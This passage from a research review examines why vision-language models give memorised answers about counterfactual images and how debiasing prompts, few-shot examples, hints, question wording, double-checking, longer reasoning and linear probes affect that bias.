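Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested opposite instructions on a different kind of conflict, in which the competing answer comes from text in the prompt. They gave models a photograph, a question and a short written description, which could be accurate, wrong or irrelevant. Their standard prompt already warned that the description might contain errors. They selected the questions that a model answered one way from the image alone and another way from the text alone. Among the replies that matched one of these two answers, they counted the share that matched the text. For Qwen2-VL-7B, an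 open model, this share averaged 16.8 percent with the instruction "Please focus on the text to answer the question" and 14.2 percent with "image" in place of "text", a difference of 2.6 points.

The image instruction had a larger effect when the description was wrong. On a standard set of photograph questions, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 28.69 to 34.27 percent and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 50.79 to 54.78 percent. Without any description, the models scored 79.45 and 85.51 percent. The instruction therefore recovered about 11 percent of the accuracy each model lost to the false text, while fine-tuning recovered far more. The share was similar on CounterCount, but the conflict there is different. A false description is in the prompt, where an instruction can refer to it, whereas the knowledge that pumas have four legs is not.

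In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the reversal to prior knowledge. Their collection, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 counterfactual images that contradict expectations about colour, count, size, weight, or place and time, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked six fairly small open models the same question twice, once with the prompt "Consider only the image to answer the question" and once with "Ignore the image to answer the question". For the Eiffel Tower image, a model that follows both prompts should answer "desert" the first time and "cityscape" the second. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to these two answers, so a reply in slightly different words could not count as a failure.

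The models satisfied both instructions for only 14.7 percent of the images. When told to consider only the image, they favoured the image's answer 45.7 percent of the time. When told to ignore the image, they favoured the usual answer 68.9 percent of the time. Since there are only two answers to compare, subtraction gives how often the instruction made no difference. The models favoured the image's answer under both instructions for 31.0 percent of the images (45.7 − 14.7), and the usual answer under both for 54.2 percent (68.9 − 14.7). Li and colleagues repeated the test with a sentence stating the same unusual fact in place of the image, and the same subtraction works there.

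| Answer the model favoured | Unusual fact in an image | Unusual fact in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as instructed | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| The unusual answer both times | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| The usual answer both times | 54.2% | 26.1% |

For about 85 percent of the images, then, the models chose the same one of the two answers whichever instruction they received. In the largest group of these images, the models kept to prior knowledge even when told to consider only the image, which is the error a debiasing prompt is meant to prevent. In a smaller but considerable group, they followed the image even when told to ignore it. For example, a model shown a watermelon with a red outer shell and asked for the shell's colour may still answer red when told to ignore the image.

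An actual debiasing prompt probably changes even fewer answers than this, because users normally compare it with no instruction, not with the opposite instruction. The models followed such instructions better when the unusual fact was stated in a sentence than when it was shown in an image. When told to use the stated fact, they favoured it 73.9 percent of the time, 28 points more often than when it was in an image, but they were about equally good at ignoring sentences and images. Li and colleagues treat the sentence as an upper bound, since it gives the answer and the model doesn't have to recognise or count anything. In all three model families, this advantage for text was greater in the larger of the two models tested. In Qwen3.5, the share of cases where both instructions worked was 18 points higher for text than for images in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 56 points higher in the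 9-billion one. A larger model that follows written context well may therefore still be hard to direct towards a picture.

### When the instruction helps

How well the instruction works depends heavily on the kind of question. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best models satisfied both instructions on nearly half of the colour questions, but the average was near zero for count and weight. Colour is directly visible, while weight has to be inferred, for example from a balance on which a pencil outweighs a basketball. Counting requires finding each part and keeping track of the total. Models also tended to favour the image on colour questions, even with little help from the instruction, and the usual number on counting questions.

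The gain in accuracy also depends on how often a model is right when it doesn't rely on recall. About 81 percent of non-canonical answers were correct on CounterCount, and about 57 percent on VLMBias, excluding the illusions. If an instruction lowered the bias rate by 4.8 points on both, and the new non-canonical answers were correct at the same rates, accuracy would rise by 3.9 points on CounterCount and 2.7 on VLMBias. The affected images may well be harder than the others, though, because the models previously gave the canonical answer on them.

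These differences fit the results so far, in which the instruction helped more with obvious scenes and colours than with an extra stripe or leg. They don't predict which model will benefit. GPT-4o gained little from Liu and colleagues' prompt, and GPT-4.1 and o3 gained little from Vo and colleagues' prompt, while o4-mini, from the same developer, gained more. No experiment here gave all of these models the same instruction and images.

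### The cost where prior knowledge is right

An instruction to disregard prior knowledge could also make a model worse at ordinary pictures. Vo and colleagues do not report accuracy on their unedited pictures with the debiasing sentence added, and ConflictVis contains only unlikely scenes. The most direct evidence comes from CounterCount, where the models averaged 91.6 percent on factual images without the instruction, and adding it had little effect.

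The two-route formula suggests that the effect on factual images should be small. With *c* held at 0.81, lowering *w* from 0.391 to 0.343 reduces predicted accuracy by only about 0.9 points. If a prompt stopped recall altogether, predicted accuracy would be 81 percent on both factual and counterfactual images, a loss of about 7 points on the first and a gain of about 32 on the second. Wang and colleagues found similar changes when worked examples pushed large Qwen3-VL models towards counting. The instruction therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy on CounterCount's factual images partly because it reduced recall so little, and a more effective prompt would need a new test on ordinary images.

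Deng and colleagues tested a similar instruction with text descriptions, which, like prior knowledge, can help a model when they are accurate. With accurate descriptions, telling the models to focus on the image lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 0.14 for Qwen2-VL-7B. With irrelevant descriptions, where the instruction should have been harmless or even useful, accuracy fell by 1.28 and 0.88 points. The effect also depended on the task. Averaged over accurate, wrong and irrelevant text, the instruction raised both models' accuracy on the photograph questions by 1.0 to 1.4 points. On questions about scanned documents, it lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 51.07 to 49.27 percent and left Qwen2-VL-7B's almost unchanged.

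## Hints, examples and the wording of the question

Adding information about the picture to a prompt can change a model's answers far more than the plain instruction does. Vo and colleagues tried this on the animals in VLMBias, which models did especially badly on. They gave two models worked examples of leg counting, and in the last version of the test also told them that the animal was unusual. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 51 points and o4-mini's by only 8.

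### Two examples and a hint

The simplest version showed two other animals before the question, one with four legs and one with five, each with a caption such as "This is a 5-legged animal." A prompt with solved examples like these is called a *few-shot* prompt. The next version used firmer captions, which said that the number "has been verified". The last version kept these captions and added a line to the question: "HINT: This is an animal with an unusual number of legs." Vo and colleagues varied the species and the order of the examples. The table gives the results in percent. Other errors were calculated by subtraction.

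| Prompt | o4-mini: correct | Canonical | Other errors | GPT-4.1: correct | Canonical | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18 | 97.25 | 2.57 | 9.52 | 79.67 | 10.81 |
| Two examples | 1.84 | 80.51 | 17.65 | 25.27 | 70.70 | 4.03 |
| Examples, firm labels | 2.57 | 77.94 | 19.49 | 23.81 | 72.53 | 3.66 |
| Examples, firm labels, hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 78.66 | 60.81 | 30.40 | 8.79 |

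Vo and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that examples do not help. This matches the results for o4-mini, but GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by almost 16 points with the examples alone. The firmer captions made no clear difference, changing accuracy by 0.7 points for one model and 1.5 for the other, about as much as one animal contributes in a set of 91. The hint had the largest effect, adding 37 points for GPT-4.1. Vo and colleagues tested it only with the examples, so its effect alone is unclear.

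### Fewer canonical answers, but few correct ones

For o4-mini, the hint greatly reduced canonical answers but mostly replaced them with other wrong numbers. Compared with the prompt that had no examples, canonical answers fell by 84.2 points, correct answers rose by 8.1 and other errors rose by 76.1. In the two-route formula, the probability of recall *w* fell from 0.97 to 0.13, but the probability of a correct count *c* was only 0.083 / 0.870, or about 0.10.

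Vo and colleagues print four of o4-mini's replies, which include short explanations. With the plain captions, o4-mini answered that a five-legged tiger had four legs and wrote that the "5-legged" label on the example giraffe "was clearly mistaken". A second reply also rejected the label on a five-legged wildebeest, even though the caption described the number as verified. A third dismissed the verified label on an elk and recommended looking at the image instead of trusting labels, then gave the wrong number for the cat in the question. With the hint, o4-mini accepted that the example animal had five legs, but counted six on a five-legged tiger and explained that the picture added two legs to the usual four.

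The prompt asked for the number before the explanation, so the explanations in these four replies may not describe how o4-mini reached its answers. The replies were also selected, and the published figures don't show which wrong numbers the model gave over the whole test. Six would be a natural guess for a mammal with an unusual number of legs, because legs normally come in pairs.

The debiasing instruction sometimes had a similar effect, replacing the canonical answer with another wrong one. For a three-legged rooster, it changed the answers of o3 and o4-mini from two legs to four. For a United States flag with twelve stripes, it changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer from thirteen to seven.

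### Could GPT-4.1 have guessed?

GPT-4.1 could have made its large gain without counting the legs. A model that always answered "five" without looking at the picture would be right for the 68 five-legged mammals among the 91 animals, or 74.7 percent of the time. Vo and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it follows from their numbers of animals. The baseline is 14 points above GPT-4.1's best score, and the prompt makes five an obvious guess because it shows a five-legged animal and then says that the next one is unusual too. A model that recognised each animal and added one to its usual number of legs would be right for all 91.

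GPT-4.1 did not follow either rule consistently, since it still gave the canonical answer 30 percent of the time, and it may have guessed in many of the other cases. Suppose that all of its non-canonical answers, 69.6 percent of the total, were "five", which is correct only for mammals. If it answered "five" equally often for birds and mammals, its accuracy would be 52 percent (0.696 × 0.747, the share of mammals). If it did so only for mammals, its accuracy would be 69.6 percent. Its actual accuracy of 60.8 percent is between these two figures, so guessing could explain the whole score.

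The examples also raised the share of GPT-4.1's non-canonical answers that were correct from 47 to 86 percent. The model may have counted more carefully, or it may have copied the number five from a five-legged example. Before it saw any examples, it had said that a five-legged elephant and a five-legged dog had six legs, and copying could have corrected such answers without any better counting. Separate scores for birds and mammals would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that only copied the number five would get every bird wrong.

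Vo and colleagues report results with the examples and the hint only for altered animals, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 would also have said that an ordinary dog had five legs. The hint would be false for an ordinary dog, and someone who wants to know how many legs an animal has usually can't say beforehand that the number is unusual. This makes the hint more useful as an experiment than as a remedy. CounterCount's warning that *some* images are altered avoids this problem because it remains true when the picture is ordinary.

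### Examples with balanced answers

Wang and colleagues designed their few-shot test so that simple guessing would not work. Where possible, each set of examples contained equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures and included every possible answer equally often, so that no single number was an obvious guess. The test also included ordinary pictures, generated or redrawn by the same image model as the altered ones so that a difference in style would not reveal the edits. The researchers used ten different sets of examples for each task and averaged the results.

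The table shows how sixteen examples changed the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, in percentage points.

| Question about | Counterfactual images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |
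| All five tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |

A model that had only learned to avoid the usual answer would have done much worse on the ordinary pictures. But accuracy on them fell only for leg counting, and by far less than it rose on the altered pictures. The model must have used the images to distinguish many of the altered pictures from the ordinary ones. This is much better evidence that examples can lead a model to use what it sees than the GPT-4.1 result is.

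Sixteen examples raised accuracy on altered leg counts by 32.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but by only 11 points for the 4-billion version and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. On the direction task, the examples made the 8-billion model 11.5 points less accurate on altered images. Shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to the small models, which suggests that they learned the format of the task but hardly used the content. Other large models also improved with sixteen examples. On ordinary and altered images combined, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 74.5 percent for Qwen3.5 27B and from 75.2 to 86.6 percent for Google's Gemma-4 31B.

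These examples require more work and computation than a debiasing prompt. Someone has to collect sixteen pictures with correct answers for each kind of question, and the model has to process all of them before the new picture. The larger models were still improving between sixteen and thirty-two examples.

A more direct example is the unedited version of the same picture. Sun and colleagues found that showing it beside the altered one often helped with counting, where a model can compare the two. It made it harder for models to judge whether an object was present, possibly because the original drew attention to the object that was now missing. Vo and colleagues showed five models an original animal beside its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The right answer was always no, but the models gave it only 11.8 percent of the time. The tendency of VLMs to answer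 yes may partly explain this.

### Naming the subject

Information in a prompt can also strengthen the prior. When Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question, accuracy fell by an average of 4.75 points, mostly because of two domains. It fell by 17.5 points on chess pieces, which account for more than half of the average drop, and by 6.7 on flags. It fell by less than 3 points in each of the other affected domains and did not fall on animals. The neutral question already mentions "chess pieces", so the added name can't have lowered accuracy simply by revealing what the picture showed.

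In this test, accuracy fell by 7.1 points for o4-mini and 2.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vo and colleagues highlight the larger drop in o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. But o4-mini also started with higher accuracy. On chess pieces it lost 65 percent of its correct answers, while Claude, which started at only 9 percent accuracy, lost 73 percent.

Alzahrani and colleagues, whose standard question names the subject, found almost no effect when they removed the name. The choice of subjects could explain much of the disagreement. CounterCount has no chessboards, and only 35 of its 554 pairs show flags. If naming a flag lowered the score by 6.7 points there, the average over all pairs would change by 0.4 points. The two results agree on animals, but the VLMBias result is weak evidence because both models were already wrong almost every time. More than a third of CounterCount's pairs show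 animals, and models' scores on those were high enough to fall.

The size of the counts may matter too. Counting about thirty chess pieces takes many steps, and a name that suggests the standard number gives the model an easy way to skip them. Most of CounterCount's counts are small. The models also differed, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off, while o4-mini reasoned at medium effort. Settling this would require testing the same models with both wordings on both sets of images.

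When Vo and colleagues wrote the name above the picture instead, their five models lost 4.49 points on average, about as much as with the name in the question. Of the two models that took both tests, o4-mini lost 6.6 points with the name above the picture and 7.1 with it in the question, while Claude lost 2.8 and 2.4. The three reasoning models lost 5.7 points on average and the other two lost 2.7. The reasoning models' higher starting scores don't explain the gap here, because these models also lost a larger share of their correct answers, 31 percent compared with 18.

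A debiasing prompt may not protect against such a caption, because it tells the model to use what is visible in the image, and the caption is visible. Vo and colleagues tested the caption and the prompt separately, so their combined effect is unknown.

### "Count" and "how many"

Vo and colleagues asked every counting question in two ways, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." For most models the wording made little difference. The five main models averaged 16.45 percent accuracy with "how many" and 17.65 percent with "count".

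The wording of the question mattered much more for Molmo, a family of open models that can point at objects by writing their coordinates. The two Molmo models pointed for 39 percent of the "how many" questions and 63 percent of the "count" questions, and their average accuracy was 15.8 points higher with "count". Vo and colleagues explain that these models learned in training to point when a prompt contains certain phrases. The word "count" therefore seems to have triggered a skill the models already had, rather than made them disregard prior knowledge.

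Among the ordinary models, GPT-4.1 scored 2.65 points higher with "count" than with "how many", and o3 scored 2.34 points higher. The debiasing sentence raised their accuracy by only about half a point each. Each wording covers only half of the answers, so the wording differences are less certain than those for the full set. If both models varied from run to run as much as o4-mini, a difference below about 2.7 points could be chance. The wording may therefore have no real effect on these two models, but the debiasing sentence has not been shown to help them more than changing the verb.

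### More specific questions

Another approach is to word the question more precisely. In *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) asked two open Qwen2.5-VL models increasingly specific questions about the VLMBias animals and starred flags. For the flags, they began with "Count the number of objects in this image", then asked for the number of stars, and finally asked for each star's position as well as the total. Accuracy improved substantially, reaching about 40 percent at best. They conclude that precise wording can partly overcome bias from prior knowledge.

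The improvement on flags is hard to interpret because their first question doesn't say which objects to count. A model that included the stripes would have given a reasonable answer but been marked wrong. The second question is the standard VLMBias one, so only the change from the second to the third tests whether extra detail helps a model that has already been told what to count. The third question also adds a new task, writing down positions. For the animals, where even the first question asked for legs, both models still struggled when the prompt asked for the position of each leg or foot. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, severely undercounted when given detailed prompts.

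In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, the same group (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) then tested specific wording on pictures of plain shapes, which have no usual number for a model to recall. They started with a request to count the distinct objects and added details such as colour, pattern and shape. The effect depended on what varied in the picture. When the background had a texture, asking for objects of a particular colour raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 9.0 to 16.8 percent and that of Kimi-VL, another open model, from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. When the objects themselves had a texture, the most detailed question lowered the accuracy of all four models, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 24.0 to 13.2 percent.

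Sengupta and colleagues suggest that details help when they separate the objects from the background and hurt when they make the model process several features of each object at once. No prior was involved, so wording can evidently change how well a model counts, as well as how often it relies on recall. In the two-route formula, a more specific question may raise or lower *c* without changing *w*. A change in accuracy after rewording a question is therefore not enough to show that the new wording reduced bias.

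## Prompts that prescribe a procedure

A prompt can also tell a model to check its first answer, find each part before counting, or reason at length before answering. These steps should help the model count correctly, so in the two-route formula they could raise *c*, the probability of a correct count, as well as lower *w*, the probability of recall. On VLMBias and CounterCount, however, their average gains have stayed below five percentage points.

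### Checking the first answer

Vo and colleagues let each model answer the usual question, then sent a follow-up message that began "Please double-check your answer" and repeated the required format. The table gives percentage accuracy on all of VLMBias.

| Model | Without follow-up | After double-checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59 | 20.86 | +4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 20.22 | +4.20 |
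| o3 | 18.50 | 21.02 | +2.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 16.00 | +2.12 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 20.61 | +0.36 |
| Average | 17.05 | 19.75 | +2.70 |

The average gain is 0.8 points larger than the gain from the debiasing sentence, which is barely within the range that chance could produce. For o4-mini, the gain is well within the variation between repeated runs.

Double-checking helped Claude more than asking again or taking a majority vote would. A fresh, independent answer is right as often as the first one on average, and a majority vote over several attempts would change little because the models nearly always repeated their answers. Picking the best of five attempts at every question would raise Claude's average score by 6.7 points and o4-mini's by 10.6. Double-checking raised Claude's score 4.6 points above its five-run average, more than two thirds of that possible gain, but did almost nothing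 for o4-mini, which had more room to improve.

The follow-up may still have worked without making the model re-examine the picture. A request to double-check suggests that the first answer was wrong, and on VLMBias it usually was. A model that changed some answers because of this suggestion would therefore rarely replace a correct one. Separating the two explanations would require a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the final answer, and a test on unedited pictures, where needless changes would lower accuracy, but Vo and colleagues report neither.

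A model asked to double-check its answer may do little checking. In one case, Claude answered that a United States flag with twelve stripes had thirteen. When asked to double-check, it first recited the flag's design, then wrote that it was looking more carefully and could count thirteen stripes, seven red and six white.

### Locating each part before counting

A prompt that spells out how to count might prevent this. For the animals, Vo and colleagues replaced the usual question with an instruction to "locate each leg individually, count them one by one" and then give the number. The results are again in percent.

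| Model | Correct, usual question | Correct, locate first | Canonical, usual question | Canonical, locate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.52 | 10.62 | 79.67 | 82.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 | 1.83 | 100.00 | 98.17 |
| o3 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 93.77 | 93.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.00 | 97.25 | 94.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 96.70 |
| Average | 2.12 | 2.80 | 94.14 | 93.05 |

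With 91 animals, the average gain is less than one animal per model. Gemini gave fewer canonical answers, but none of the new answers was right. GPT-4.1 made fewer errors of other kinds, but an increase in canonical answers offset about three quarters of that reduction.

The replies about a five-legged lion suggest why. All five models listed four legs. o4-mini named them front left, front right, hind left and hind right. o3 added visual detail, such as a hind leg "partly visible behind the nearer hind leg", and Claude remarked that four was the normal number for lions. A model can write such a list from its knowledge of lions. The usual names also cover only four legs, so a model that starts with them is likely to stop at four.

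The prompt asked for locations, but a model could answer with words that did not refer to any particular place in the picture. Ding and colleagues ruled this out by requesting boxes. Even asking for each leg's position may not be enough, as Sengupta and colleagues found with the same animals.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Vo and colleagues grouped the VLMBias answers of o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4 by the number of tokens in this reasoning. Accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40 percent on part of the questions, then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. Past the peak, the models therefore gave the canonical answer less often but miscounted more.

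The decline comes from relatively few answers. Each model answered 2,778 questions, but the group with the longest reasoning contains 57 answers for Grok-4, 13 for o4-mini and one for o3. For 36 percent of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

This pattern does not show that length causes accuracy, because the models determined how long to reason, and the type of question can affect both length and accuracy. For example, o4-mini was right on 0.18 percent of the animal questions and 44.10 percent of the chess piece questions. Suppose nine in ten of its short answers were about animals and nine in ten of its long ones were about chess pieces. Accuracy would be about 5 percent for short answers and 40 percent for long ones, even if length made no difference to either kind of question.

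Noticing the edit could also cause the longer reasoning, since a model that detects a fifth leg has a conflict to resolve and may write more. Accuracy could then fall at the longest lengths because hard questions produce both long reasoning and errors. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), reasoning length predicts hallucination, meaning an answer that the image does not support, with a score of 0.776. This means that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer would have longer reasoning than a randomly chosen sound one about 78 percent of the time. Length is therefore a useful warning sign, even if it does not cause the errors.

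Comparing different models doesn't settle whether reasoning helps either. The three reasoning models in the main VLMBias test averaged 18.3 percent accuracy, compared with 15.2 percent for the other two, but the advantage came entirely from chess pieces. Without them, the reasoning models averaged 15.0 percent and the others 16.3 percent. GPT-5 later scored 84.72 percent on chess pieces but only 4.76 percent on animal legs. Reasoning may help a model keep count of many separate objects more than it helps it notice an unexpected leg.

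Alzahrani and colleagues ran a more direct test by switching reasoning on and off in the same four models, one small and one large from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, reasoning raised average accuracy on CounterCount's altered images by 3.8 points on four-option questions and 4.6 points on open questions. The bias rate fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, so other errors fell slightly too. Their warning and instruction produced a gain of about the same size, though that figure is an average over sixteen models.

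Even this comparison changed both whether the models reasoned and how they chose tokens. The models always picked the most probable next token when they answered without reasoning, but drew tokens at random according to their probabilities when they reasoned. The researchers also ran the reasoning test only once. Still, the comparison is much better evidence than the VLMBias correlation, because the same models answered the same questions under both settings.

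The effect of reasoning on other visual tasks varies widely. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares the two settings in twelve open models, with five runs of each. Reasoning raised accuracy by 13.9 points on a colour-counting task and lowered it by 8.9 points on a volume task. The average gain across all tasks was 0.9 points.

### Can reasoning make a model see less?

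Some research suggests that reasoning can make a model rely less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of perception, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people where there were four. The reasoning models also gave less weight to the visual tokens and more to the instruction, and this shift grew as the reasoning became longer.

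These models have had extra training that their originals have not, so the comparison alone can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore also controlled the length of the reasoning directly. They capped the number of tokens, added the word "Wait" to make a model continue, or adjusted its internal vectors towards those typical of longer or shorter reasoning. Performance generally rose and then fell as length increased. Short or moderate reasoning worked better on perception tests, while longer reasoning worked better on mathematical problems with pictures. Leaving the reasoning empty made these models worse at both. These experiments are stronger evidence that length matters than the grouping of VLMBias answers, although adjusting internal vectors may change more than length.

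Later studies look at what models do during the extra steps. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) found that reasoning shifted models' attention to irrelevant parts of the image, and that models attended more to the relevant parts when they answered correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) traced most invented details to associative steps, in which a model moves from what the picture shows to related ideas. For example, a model shown a picture of a five-legged lion might remark on how lions usually walk.

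Newer models do not always follow this pattern. On CounterCount, reasoning made the four models from 2026 rely less on the canonical count. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test of hallucination in settings with a known correct answer, found that extended reasoning reduced perceptual errors from 2.8 to 1.1 percent in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7 to 1.7 percent in Opus 4.6. Errors about cause and effect rose from 19.7 to 24.0 percent in Sonnet and from 20.1 to 25.2 percent in Opus. The proposed explanation is that careful reading is enough to answer a perceptual question, while predicting what happens next gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps. HalluWorld's perceptual questions involve reading supplied context, so the results are only indirect evidence about counting legs in a photograph.

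### Chain of Counterfactual Thought

An earlier approach demonstrated the procedure with solved examples. *Learning Chain of Counterfactual Thought for Bias-Robust Vision-Language Reasoning* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhao, 2024) introduces CoBRa, a collection built from Wikipedia pictures and edited versions of them. Each question comes with the steps needed to answer it. For "How many frogs are there in the image?", the steps are to find the frogs and count them. If an edit turns one of six frogs into a snake, the steps stay the same but the answer becomes five.

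Chain of Counterfactual Thought trains a small separate model to predict the steps for answering a new question. A search then finds solved examples with similar steps, even if their subjects are quite different. The prompt includes each example's original and edited pictures, question, steps, related facts and answer, and tells the VLM to mimic the examples.

On the edited pictures, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 18.9 to 38.3 percent and that of GPT-4V, a stronger model, from 36.7 to 41.8 percent. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the original pictures also rose, from 63.1 to 76.4 percent, so much of its gain was not specific to edited pictures. The gap between its accuracy on the originals and on the edited pictures narrowed by only 6.1 points. Some of the questions, such as the one about frogs, have no canonical answer, so CoBRa measures more than resistance to prior knowledge.

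The written steps did matter in this method. Without them, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.3 percent on the edited pictures. It scored 32.1 percent with only original examples, 33.7 percent with only edited ones and 38.3 percent with both. Wang and colleagues' balanced examples (2026) produced much larger gains in large models than Chain of Counterfactual Thought did in GPT-4V.

### Written checks without visual checks

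All these procedures are limited because a model can write out each step without using the image again. Writing "let me look again" doesn't make the encoder process the image again. The backbone can reuse the same image vectors, but it can also continue from the text it has already written, which is now part of its input.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests whether models re-examine an image when they say they are doing so. It replaces the image while a model is reasoning, so a model that checks again should notice that the image no longer matches its earlier reasoning. In its experiments on fifteen models, models said they were checking again but did not examine the image closely enough to detect the change.

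Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, instead left the image alone and inserted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap in the picture. They tested ten open reasoning models and counted only questions that each model could answer correctly without the false sentence. On photographs of everyday scenes, the models gave the right answer 50 percent of the time and the answer implied by the false sentence 46 percent of the time. They did no better on questions that a model had originally answered with a probability above 0.99, so uncertainty about the picture does not explain the errors.

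The models were much better at checking the false sentence against text than against photographs. Average recovery rose from 50 to 86 percent when a written description containing the correct fact replaced the photograph. When the models had the photographs, starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image" lowered recovery in all ten.

A canonical answer that appears early in a model's reasoning may have the same effect as the inserted sentence. Lyu and colleagues found that models recovered better on charts and mathematical problems, where a false value often led to an unusual result. Four legs on a lion would not look unusual, so that error could be even harder to correct. This is an inference, because their experiment did not test images that contradict well-known facts.

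Telling the models to check the inserted sentence was an imperfect remedy because it also led them to "correct" true statements. Other methods bring visual evidence back into the reasoning. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a system that draws a marker on the relevant part of the picture and returns the marked picture to the model. The system in *Look on Demand* (2026) requests visual evidence as needed during reasoning. When GPT-5 judged reasoning records on 200 questions, the share free of hallucination was 9 percentage points higher for this system than for DDCoT, an older step-by-step method that also consults a visual model repeatedly.

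## Why the error can survive the instruction

Since the vision encoder in the common VLM design processes the image alone, a debiasing prompt can influence only the backbone. Let *E* stand for the encoder together with the projection, *I* for the image, *q* for the question and *d* for the debiasing instruction. The visual tokens are *z* = *E*(*I*), and the backbone computes the probability of each answer *a* from everything it receives:

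without the instruction: P(*a* | *z*, *q*)

with the instruction: P(*a* | *z*, *q*, *d*)

The visual tokens *z* are the same in both cases.

This limits what any wording can achieve. Suppose a heron's added third leg is so thin that the encoder produces the same tokens for the edited picture as for the original. The backbone then receives identical input for both pictures, so it must give "three" the same probability for both. If an instruction raises that probability to 60 percent, accuracy on the edited heron rises to 60 percent, but accuracy on the ordinary heron can't exceed 40 percent. No prompt can raise average accuracy over the pair above 50 percent. Real encoders rarely produce exactly the same tokens for two different pictures, but the smaller the difference, the harder it is for the backbone to use.

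The position of the instruction may matter too. In most language backbones, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the picture comes first, the instruction can influence only the tokens that follow it, not how the backbone processes the visual tokens. If the instruction comes first, it can influence that processing, but still not what the encoder extracted. This argument does not apply to some VLMs, which let the text influence how they encode an image.

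For the others, an instruction can help with the five-legged puma only if the visual tokens encode the fifth leg and the backbone can use that information.

### Finding the leg count inside a model

Vo and colleagues used a *linear probe* to test whether the internal vectors of LLaVA-OneVision-S contain information about the extra leg. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and, in this case, classifies the picture as "five legs" if the total is high enough. The model's encoder produces one vector for each patch of an image, so the researchers first averaged the vectors across each picture. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probe on 5,598 of them and tested it on 696 others.

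Separate probes were trained on the encoder's output, the vectors after the projection and the last layer of the backbone. The test was repeated with pictures cropped to the lower half of the animal and with drawings of four or five rectangles. The table gives the accuracy of the probes and the full model in percent.

| | Whole animal | Cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on encoder output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
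| Probe after projection | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe on last backbone layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| Full model's answers | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

On pictures of whole animals, the full model did no better than chance. It answered "four" for 99.43 percent of the animals edited to have five legs, and for nearly all of the ordinary ones. Yet a probe on the last layer could tell whether most of the pictures had been edited. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the edit and that the language model overrides this evidence with memorised knowledge.

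The evidence is stronger for the first part of this conclusion than for the second. Vo and colleagues interpret the falling probe accuracy as a sign that the language model increasingly biases the vectors towards the memorised answer. But on whole animals, 4.0 of the 6.2 points were lost at the projection, before the language model had processed anything. On the cropped pictures, probe accuracy was higher in the last backbone layer than after the projection.

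A successful probe also doesn't show that the model could have used the same information. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples and only had to choose between two answers. It may have detected a fifth leg without counting, because an extra leg increases the share of the picture that looks like a leg, and a weighted sum of averaged vectors could detect that increase. The probe also used an average over the whole picture, so its success doesn't show that the information reached the last position in the input, where the backbone computes its answer.

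The probe may also have detected traces of editing. If Vo and colleagues produced the larger collection in the same way as VLMBias, Gemini edited only the images of five-legged animals. These traces could have contributed to the probe's success on the animals, but they can't explain its success on the rectangles.

The rectangle results also cast doubt on prior knowledge as the main explanation. A drawing of rectangles has no usual count for a model to recall, yet the full model was right only 65.52 percent of the time, while the probe on its last layer made no mistakes. The gap was 34 points for rectangles and 39 points for whole animals, so much of the gap for animals could come from a general difficulty in turning visual information into a number.

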